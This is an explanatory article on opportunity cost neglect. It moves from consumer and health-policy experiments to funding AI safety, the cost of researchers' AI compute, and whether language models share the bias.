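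Weiss explains the result with two imaginary people who both choose the theatre over a concert and then fall ill on the night. Ms. Inter had received one offer, to attend either event. Mr. Exter had received two separate free tickets, which happened to be for the same evening. Each has lost a night at the theatre, but Mr. Exter is likely to feel he has missed the concert as well. If the theatre was worth $40 to him and the concert $35, his illness cost him $40, though it may feel more like $75.

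Weiss and Kivetz call Mr. Exter's constraint external because it comes from time, money or space rather than from the offer itself. Across five studies, they found that external constraints lead people to imagine ways of using all the options, so failing to use the chosen one feels like losing the whole set. The effect appeared only among people who wanted all the options at once. The studies concern plans that people fail to carry out, not decisions about whether to buy a video, but a shopper's budget is also an external constraint.

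The same error might help explain why, in the experiments by Plantinga and colleagues, listing other purchases discouraged people from buying the tablet so much more than a short phrase did. A person who has just listed a coat, a weekend away and a new bicycle may feel that buying the tablet means giving up all of them, when it means giving up only the best one. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by asking some people to list one item and others to list several.

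### Is buying less an improvement?

Suppose a film is worth 10 to a buyer and the best alternative is worth 8. A buyer who gives the alternative half its proper weight values it at 4 and buys the film, which is the right decision despite the neglect. A reminder that restores the proper weight doesn't change that decision, but one that raises it to 1.5 times the proper weight makes the alternative seem worth 12, so the buyer wrongly passes up the film. A researcher who sees only that fewer people bought the film can't tell whether the reminder corrected a mistake or caused one.

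To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what people did with the money they kept and how much they valued it. In the mug experiment, Frederick and colleagues recorded which mug each student took, but not what happened to the $6.01.

Choices about payment dates are easier to judge because the return from waiting can be compared with interest rates elsewhere. Waiting 80 days to receive £30 instead of £25 is a return of 20%. Anyone who can borrow £25 for those 80 days at a cost of less than £5 could spend the money now, repay the loan from the later payment and have money left over. Read and colleagues note that people often refuse to wait even when the implied interest is far above what they could normally earn. For these choices, a shift towards patience is probably an improvement for most people, though not for someone who needs the money today and can't borrow. The value of a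 mug or a stereo depends on the buyer's tastes, so there is no similar standard for judging those purchases.

Earlier research, including some by Frederick, found that people rarely regret choosing the better and more expensive product. This might seem to show that a reminder that steers them to the cheaper one leads to a worse choice. Frederick and colleagues are not persuaded, because the opportunity costs of past spending may be even easier to neglect than those of present spending. Years later, the owner still has the good stereo but no record of what else the money would have bought. The lack of regret may therefore result from the same bias.

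Satisfaction ratings may also not be a neutral test of whether a reminder improved a decision, because the reminder itself may change how people rate the options afterwards. Three experiments in *Opportunity Cost Neglect Attenuates the Effect of Choices on Preferences* compared people's ratings of the option they chose and the one they gave up. The gap between the ratings was wider when the alternative had been explicit when they chose.

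Spiller recommends a balance in *Constrained consumers* (2011), a University of Chicago release about his research. He warns that dwelling on what one gives up can increase regret and make every option look worse. People who neglect opportunity costs could divide their budgets into shorter periods or narrower categories, which makes the trade-offs easier to see. People who fixate on them could use longer periods or broader categories, and might enjoy their purchases more, "at least in the short run".

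Nobody can compare a purchase with every alternative, as the researcher with the $3 cognac truffle found, so buyers have to decide how many to consider. Considering more alternatives doesn't always weaken the case for buying. When he thought of his satellite television, he realised that cancelling it would pay for all the truffles he wanted.

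## How does the bias bear on safety spending and research choices?

The closest evidence on public budgets comes from health care. Persson and Tinghög asked 957 people to act as policymakers and decide whether to invest in a public health programme. Some were members of the Swedish public, and others were international experts on setting health-care priorities. A reminder that the money could fund other health programmes cut support by six to ten percentage points. *The psychology of opportunity costs* (2021), a summary of Tinghög's work by the Swedish research organisation SNS, reports the effect in both groups. But only 148 experts completed this part of the survey. With 74 who saw the reminder and 74 who didn't, a single yes-or-no comparison has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the experts' result is much less certain than the public's.

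The same paper included a consumer purchase, where the reminder had no reliable effect overall. It reduced buying among younger participants and increased it among older ones, but the researchers found this pattern only when they explored the data afterwards. In an unpublished experiment on health-care rationing, the two researchers found no effect of a reminder.

Persson and Tinghög conclude that opportunity cost neglect wastes public money and makes demand for public spending artificially high. The experiment supports the claim about demand better than the claim about waste. If officials read the same reminder of opportunity costs before every decision, support for all programmes might fall without anyone learning which programme helps patients most.

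*Foregone and predicted futures* (2021) found a similar effect outside health care. It surveyed residents of outlying Israeli towns about investment in railways, and prompting them to think of alternatives changed their preferences. The prompt worked less well on people new to the policy, which the paper links to impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly a future event will affect one's feelings. AI policy is new to almost everyone, so reminders might work less well there too, but that is a guess.

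### The prominence effect

People choosing between two options tend to take the one that is better on the attribute that seems most important or easiest to defend, even after saying that the options are equally good. Psychologists call this the prominence effect. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) tested it on medical treatments.

In one scenario, about 1,000 Swedish adults imagined having a cancer that would kill them within a year without treatment. One treatment cost a million kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The other was identical except that it killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments, with their own figure filled in. A second scenario involved back surgery with a 2% risk of paralysis.

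The public chose the safer treatment 92% of the time and the experts 84%, though the choices should have split about evenly if the figures reflected what people really thought. Suppose a participant had written 1.5 million kronor. Treating all 1,000 patients the safer way would then cost an extra 500 million kronor and save ten lives, or 50 million per life. The same money might save more than ten patients elsewhere in the health service.

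The result leaves out many people because the researchers excluded anyone who gave the safer treatment a cost no higher than the riskier one's. This removed 46% of the public in the cancer scenario, many of whom were probably refusing to put a price on lives. The remaining participants had called the treatments equally good, so by their own account they lost nothing by picking the safer one. Their consistent lean toward it suggests that they would pay more than they had stated, but it doesn't show how much more. Persson and colleagues propose asking how far the cost would have to rise before people switched.

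The study also partly attributes health systems' neglect of opportunity costs to the prominence effect. But participants could see the cost, so they hadn't simply forgotten it. The results don't show whether they ignored what the money could do for other patients or gave it too little weight.

Tinghög argues that patient safety often overrides every other aim, and that decision-makers rarely discuss other uses of the money when the goal is to reduce a risk. The same could happen with AI safety, since preventing harm is easy to defend. But in a company racing to release a model, speed may be the most prominent aim, and safety would then get too few resources. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI funders, laboratory managers or regulators neglect opportunity costs, so applying the research to their decisions is an inference from studies of shoppers, donors and health-care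 choices.

### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million per life that US government agencies use when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US economic output per person (about $85,000). If the danger lies 10 to 20 years ahead, people could spread the cost over that time at 5–10% of income a year.

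That calculation assumes that money can remove the whole risk. To allow for less effective spending, Jones models a person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The best share to spend on the risk, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v,

where δ is the size of the risk, v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Ten million dollars is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a 1% risk and an η of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

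The full model adds diminishing returns. In the baseline case, spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the 1% risk, and unlimited spending could remove half. The best policy in that case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
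| --- | --- |
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk, not 50% | 12.5% |
| The lives of one future generation also count | 29.5% |

More effective spending lowers the best share to 12.5% because less money is then enough.

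Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, such as a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%. One per cent of US GDP is about $850 per person, or close to $300 billion a year. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't the probability that such spending is worthwhile. The result also depends on how effective the spending is. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the baseline case brings about $3 of benefit. If the spending were a fifth as effective, that dollar would bring 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

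In this model, the only other use of the money is consumption, so a spending total that passes the test is worth more than the ordinary goods people give up for it. Any particular safety project might still not be the best use of the money, because another AI project might reduce the risk more, or the same dollar might do more good against pandemics. Jones notes that the framework could also apply to asteroids or climate change. Spending on several risks might pass the test at once, and a government that couldn't afford to tackle them all would have to rank them.

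Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how AI develops. If a safety rule delays a medical advance, the delay is part of the rule's cost, but the model doesn't include it. Jones's 2024 paper on the trade-off between AI's benefits and dangers found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. For comparison, Lashkari puts US spending on climate mitigation at 0.6–1.2% of GDP and investment in AI at about 1%.

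### Could the money do more good elsewhere?

Some critics accept that AI safety matters but think other work matters more. *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page on a personal wiki, gives several possible reasons. Another danger, such as a biological one, may be more likely to kill people or may arrive sooner. Safety research may also achieve little until there are advanced systems to test it on. This last reason is much weaker now that AI companies test monitoring and security measures on agents their own researchers use every day.

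The wiki's author calls opportunity cost the only argument on the list that is not "totally weak", but admits to having no concrete better cause in mind. Without a specific alternative to compare with AI safety, the argument is a good reason to keep looking for better causes but a poor reason to move money now.

Supporters of AI safety often reply that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within a decade justifies the spending, because so much is at stake. This shows that the expected benefit is large, but so is that of preventing nuclear war. Comparing the two requires estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war, the chance that AI arrives later than expected, and how well civilisation could recover from each disaster. It also requires estimating what one more dollar would achieve in each field, which depends on how much work others are already doing. Some safety measures could also do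 harm, for example by holding back AI that would have helped medical researchers, and money spent on those would be wasted even if it had no other use.

Funders can account for opportunity cost by setting a funding bar, which is the benefit per dollar of the best alternative use of their budget. A new project then has to exceed that benefit per dollar, which is harder than being worth more than it costs.

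Suppose a $1 million project would prevent 30 AI incidents that each cause $50,000 of damage. It would avoid $1.5 million of damage, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But the same money could fund two $500,000 projects that would each prevent 20 incidents, avoiding $2 million of damage in total. To be worth funding, the large project would therefore need to avoid at least $2 of damage per dollar spent, and it avoids only $1.50. A funder who considered only the large project would see a net gain of $500,000 and overlook the ten additional incidents the money could have prevented.

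The large project would be better if only one of the smaller projects existed and the other $500,000 could prevent only eight incidents, because the alternative would then prevent 28 in total. It would also be better if the two smaller projects overlapped so much that together they prevented fewer than 30 different incidents.

### What a day of AI costs a researcher

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, according to company figures reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The figure was a little over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Both amounts use the list prices that outside customers pay to run the models. The Rundown AI noted of the August figure that list prices don't show what OpenAI itself pays.

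The opportunity cost depends on what else the chips could have done, which even OpenAI's actual bill would not show. If they would have stood idle, it is close to zero, but if another experiment was waiting for them, it is the value of that experiment. Suppose a researcher uses $2,400 of agent time to tidy up some code, when the same chips could have run a test with a 5% chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise waste $200,000 of training. That test is worth $10,000 on average, which is the opportunity cost of tidying the code.

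OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would trade for three months of access to the most advanced agents. The median answer was 40% of the headcount. Although the trade was hypothetical, this figure is closer to an opportunity cost than the list price is, because it measures what the team would give up.

Researchers' time may be scarcer than computing power. In October, OpenAI's agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and people had to step in on the rest. Researchers complained about "AI slop", and OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error. A researcher who starts another agent because computing seems cheap may later spend an hour checking its work, when that hour would have been better spent on something else.

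### Comparing the alternatives

A short procedure can help to avoid these mistakes:

1. Name the scarce resource. It could be money, computing power or the time of the few people who can check the results.
2. List real alternatives, including saving the resource for later. A vague "better cause" doesn't count until someone can describe it.
3. Compare them at the margin, by estimating what the next dollar or hour would add to each one. The importance of a whole field doesn't answer this.
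4. Check that the resource would move. If a donor will only pay for one project, cancelling it frees no money for another.

OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows why the fourth step matters. The company restricted its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, Astra's computing power fell by 59.2% in the training workloads OpenAI analysed. Use by other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2%.

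Most of the freed computing power therefore went to work on other models, which wasn't necessarily safety research. After an earlier restriction in July, by contrast, most of the computing power that Astra still used went to testing safety and security improvements. The 85% also doesn't measure how much research value OpenAI kept, because researchers had presumably ranked the replacement experiments lower, or they would have run them first.

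Reminding people what else the money could buy for only one of the options can also tilt a decision. If a manager tells a committee that the $10 million for a safety evaluation could pay for a new training run, the reminder counts against the evaluation. It would count against capabilities work if the manager instead said that the training run would use up $10 million that could pay for safety research. If the small average effect from the earlier experiments carried over, support for a project would drop from 50% to about 43%, which could decide a close vote.

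Costs that companies publish can work in the same way. According to SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, OpenAI's safety monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. Someone who hears only this figure may think mainly of the research OpenAI could have done instead, while someone who hears only about the harm that monitoring prevents may not think of that research at all. Because a reminder can overcorrect the bias, it is fairer to present both options with their opportunity costs. Persson and colleagues recommend structured procedures that set out the advantages and disadvantages of each option, so that officials also have to justify what they turn down.

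### Do language models neglect opportunity costs?

AI agents could eventually make some of these decisions. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. There seems to be no direct test of whether language models neglect opportunity costs, but two studies from 2026 looked at related problems.

Liu, Ding and Barrett (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge patients' risk. Sometimes missing a sick patient was the worse mistake, and sometimes a false alarm was. The researchers could tell from each model's internal activity which mistake was worse. But the models' decisions responded correctly to the seriousness of both kinds of mistake in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording. This resembles underweighting more than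 forgetting, because the models had the information but did not use it reliably. All four models date from 2024 and are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The other study, *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), found that ChatGPT and Qwen, a Chinese model, copied human preferences in their choices, but less often when copying was costly. A model might therefore copy people's neglect of opportunity costs when little is at stake. Researchers could test this by giving a model the 2009 video choice with and without the reminder. They would need to change the details, because a model trained on descriptions of the experiment might recognise it.
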